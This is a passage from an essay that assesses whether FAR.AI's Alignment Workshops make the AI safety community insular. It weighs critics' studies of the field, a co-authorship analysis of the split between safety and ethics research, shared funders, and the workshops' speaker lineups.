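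FAR.AI could run a better test by using its application forms to identify guests who were new to safety research and counting how many later published on it. This would show whether newcomers usually stayed in the field, though not whether the workshop was the reason.

### What people without an invitation could follow

People who are not invited can watch nearly all the prepared talks online. Some could also hear similar material in person at *Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an official NeurIPS tutorial held on the morning of 2 December, the second day of the San Diego workshop. Bengio presented a safety argument for his plan, and Adam Kalai of OpenAI covered evaluation and oversight. The tutorial's recordings and slides are also public.

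In San Diego, conference attendees could hear two of the workshop's speakers without FAR.AI's approval. But the organizers had not brought the two audiences together, and Bengio's appearance at the tutorial overlapped with the workshop's second morning, so people had to choose between them.

Outsiders may lose more by missing the discussions than by missing the talks. In a discussion, a stranger might correct a mistake in their project or suggest working together. Gleave told Transformer that by the time important machine learning papers appear at a conference, people have usually seen them on Twitter. If that is also true of the workshops' talks, recordings give outsiders what was already easiest to get. FAR.AI's open socials gave people in town some chance to have such discussions.

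### What the critics studied

Several critics have argued that AI safety is an insular field. None of the studies behind these arguments examined the Alignment Workshops, so they can suggest what might go wrong at such an event but can't show that it did.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examine online forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions, and argue that in all these settings recruitment and research reinforce each other, so that people learn what to worry about from the same community that later judges their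 work.

The organizers of the official ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 used prizes to encourage work on existential risk, so organizers can reward one view of what matters even when their event is part of the conference.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the community keeps its influence because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. The Alignment Workshops fit this description because they bring together staff from frontier labs and government institutes. However, they recruit different people. The study opens with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group and reads *Superintelligence*, while the workshops began with established researchers who had not formed their views in a reading group. Such people are harder to persuade and have less to gain from agreeing with their hosts.

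Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) raise a different objection in *AI Safety for Everyone*, that treating AI safety as mainly a matter of existential risk may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, and may make those who doubt the risk resist safety measures altogether. To show how broad the research is, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and added papers by following the references in 11 influential ones. They screened 2,783 papers and kept 383.

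The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers. Others covered problems such as attacks on models, poor monitoring, and agents that take dangerous actions while learning. Only a few directly discussed existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary engineering safety, like that of aircraft or medicines, and should welcome people who approach it that way.

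The reviewers' search partly produced this result. They looked for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", so they were bound to find many robustness papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. They also excluded discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the existential risk community debates its ideas, a limitation they acknowledge. The review is good evidence that researchers work on safety for many reasons, but it does not measure exclusion, because the reviewers did not ask anyone whether talk of existential risk had put them off.

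Atoosa Kasirzadeh is the critic with the most direct connection to the workshops. Ten months after the review appeared, she was on the San Diego workshop's program committee and gave a lightning talk about hidden pitfalls of AI systems that do science. FAR.AI was evidently willing to give a prominent critic some say in the program, though one committee place does not prove that the workshop adopted her broader view of safety.

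A critique in Transformer, based on interviews and reporting, argues that safety researchers gained speed by building their own training programs, funders and places to publish, but lost some of the scrutiny and public trust that come with academic institutions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish at the usual machine learning venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

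A workshop beside NeurIPS should help correct that attitude, because it puts such people in a room with academics they don't already work with. It could also make the problem worse by giving them a private alternative to the conference. The result depends on who gets in and whether the guests stay for the conference afterwards. Krueger has spoken at two of the workshops, so he apparently thinks they are worth attending despite his criticism of the field.

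### The gap between safety and ethics

The most quantitative study of closure, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines who writes papers with whom. The study used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 100,000 at 12 conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, between 2020 and 2025. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, as pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and otherwise as mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by their papers and mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

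There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 that mixed the two. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category, more than chance would predict. Five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. If the labels in the same network were assigned at random, the figure would be 21.5%.

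They also describe the connection between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same group would still lie on 52.9% of the paths if the labels were shuffled at random. Most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors and has little to do with safety and ethics. The gap is real by their measures, but more than half of the authors in the network counted as mixed, meaning they had at least some work on both sides.

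These results concern the field as a whole. The data leave out the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, so they contain few papers that could have come from meetings at an Alignment Workshop. Workshops are also good at encouraging people to read and argue with one another, which co-authorship doesn't capture unless they write a paper together.

The workshops' programs show a similar gap. None of the published talk titles from San Francisco to San Diego mentions bias, fairness or discrimination, and neither does FAR.AI's account of the Seoul talks. This is striking because ethics papers are about as numerous as safety papers at the 12 conferences Roytburg and Miller studied, though three of those conferences specialize in ethics or security.

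Some speakers raised concerns that an ethics researcher would recognize, though the workshops approached them mostly through technical evaluation and governance. In San Diego, Divya Siddarth described research in 70 countries on cultural and religious differences in what people want from AI, and Anka Reuel of Stanford criticized the quality of the tests that regulators and companies rely on. In Seoul, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts publicly available models, asked whose cultural values spread with the most widely used ones. Samuel Simko of EuroSafeAI presented tests in which models often agreed to help with surveillance or rewriting history.

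FAR.AI has not published whom it invited, so the lack of fairness researchers among the speakers does not show that it overlooked them. Some may have declined. Roytburg and Miller describe the "distraction argument", the view that concern about unlikely future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Someone who believes this might not want to be associated with an alignment event. On the other side, some engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to apply when training a model.

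A specialist meeting has no duty to represent every subject related to AI, and FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, specializes too. This is a good defense of a workshop on alignment in the narrow sense. It is a weaker defense of a series whose programs already cover privacy, democracy, biological weapons and European law, and which could easily include a talk on discrimination.

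### Insiders, shared funders and a fixed idea of risk

The argument that the events kept the community closed rests partly on the critics' studies and partly on how the events are run. FAR.AI's staff and committees choose the guests, and much of the discussion is private.

The committees have at least changed from one edition to the next. FAR.AI lists the members of four committees. Gleave was on three of them, and the 13 other members each served once. *Singapore Alignment Workshop*, for example, names Ponnurangam Kumaraguru of IIIT Hyderabad in India and Diyi Yang of Stanford. New members know different people, which should reduce the tendency to invite friends of earlier guests, although FAR.AI also chooses the committees.

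Shared funders are a problem for the whole field. Coefficient Giving, FAR.AI's largest backer, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to Transformer. A speaker, the host and several guests may therefore all depend on the same grantmaker.

Some of the critics share these funders. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article, and Schmidt Sciences, another of FAR.AI's backers, was the main funder of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. Both funders have paid for work that criticizes the field they support. It would be more worrying if neither had, but published criticism from an independent magazine or a professor is little evidence of how freely junior researchers speak in informal conversation.

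FAR.AI's page for the Seoul workshop also gives the goal as understanding the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and finding ways to reduce them. People who think AGI is a distraction, or that the term means little, can see before applying that the hosts disagree with them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simpler definition, under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. They argue that many safety researchers and organizations talk about the field in a way that conflicts with this definition. Under it, a study of biased hiring software would belong at a safety workshop as much as one on deceptive models.

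Not all the speakers have accepted FAR.AI's framing. At the Seoul event, whose stated subject was AGI, they disagreed about what to regulate and how. Kim said that Korean law defines safety as protecting citizens from the risks of AI and preserving trust in a society that uses it. He argued that governments should decide which systems need mandatory tests partly by how widely they are used and how sensitive the setting is, because even a small specialized model can do real harm. On the same panel, Casper and Lisa Soder of the European AI Office both worried that governments might copy one another's rules before anyone knew which worked.

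Moving the workshops into the official program would not satisfy every critic either. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists constrain what mainstream computer science publications can discuss (reported in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). They make this argument in their introduction to the journal issue that published the study by Ahmed and colleagues. If they are right, an official workshop with a call for papers would also be limited in what it could discuss, even though more people could attend.

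Roytburg and Miller's remedy is more specific. They recommend joint conference tracks and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. An official workshop with such a rule would depend on enough mixed teams submitting papers. FAR.AI chooses its guests, so it could invite a fairness researcher and an alignment researcher to prepare a session together, or ask a fairness researcher to choose the speakers for one afternoon.
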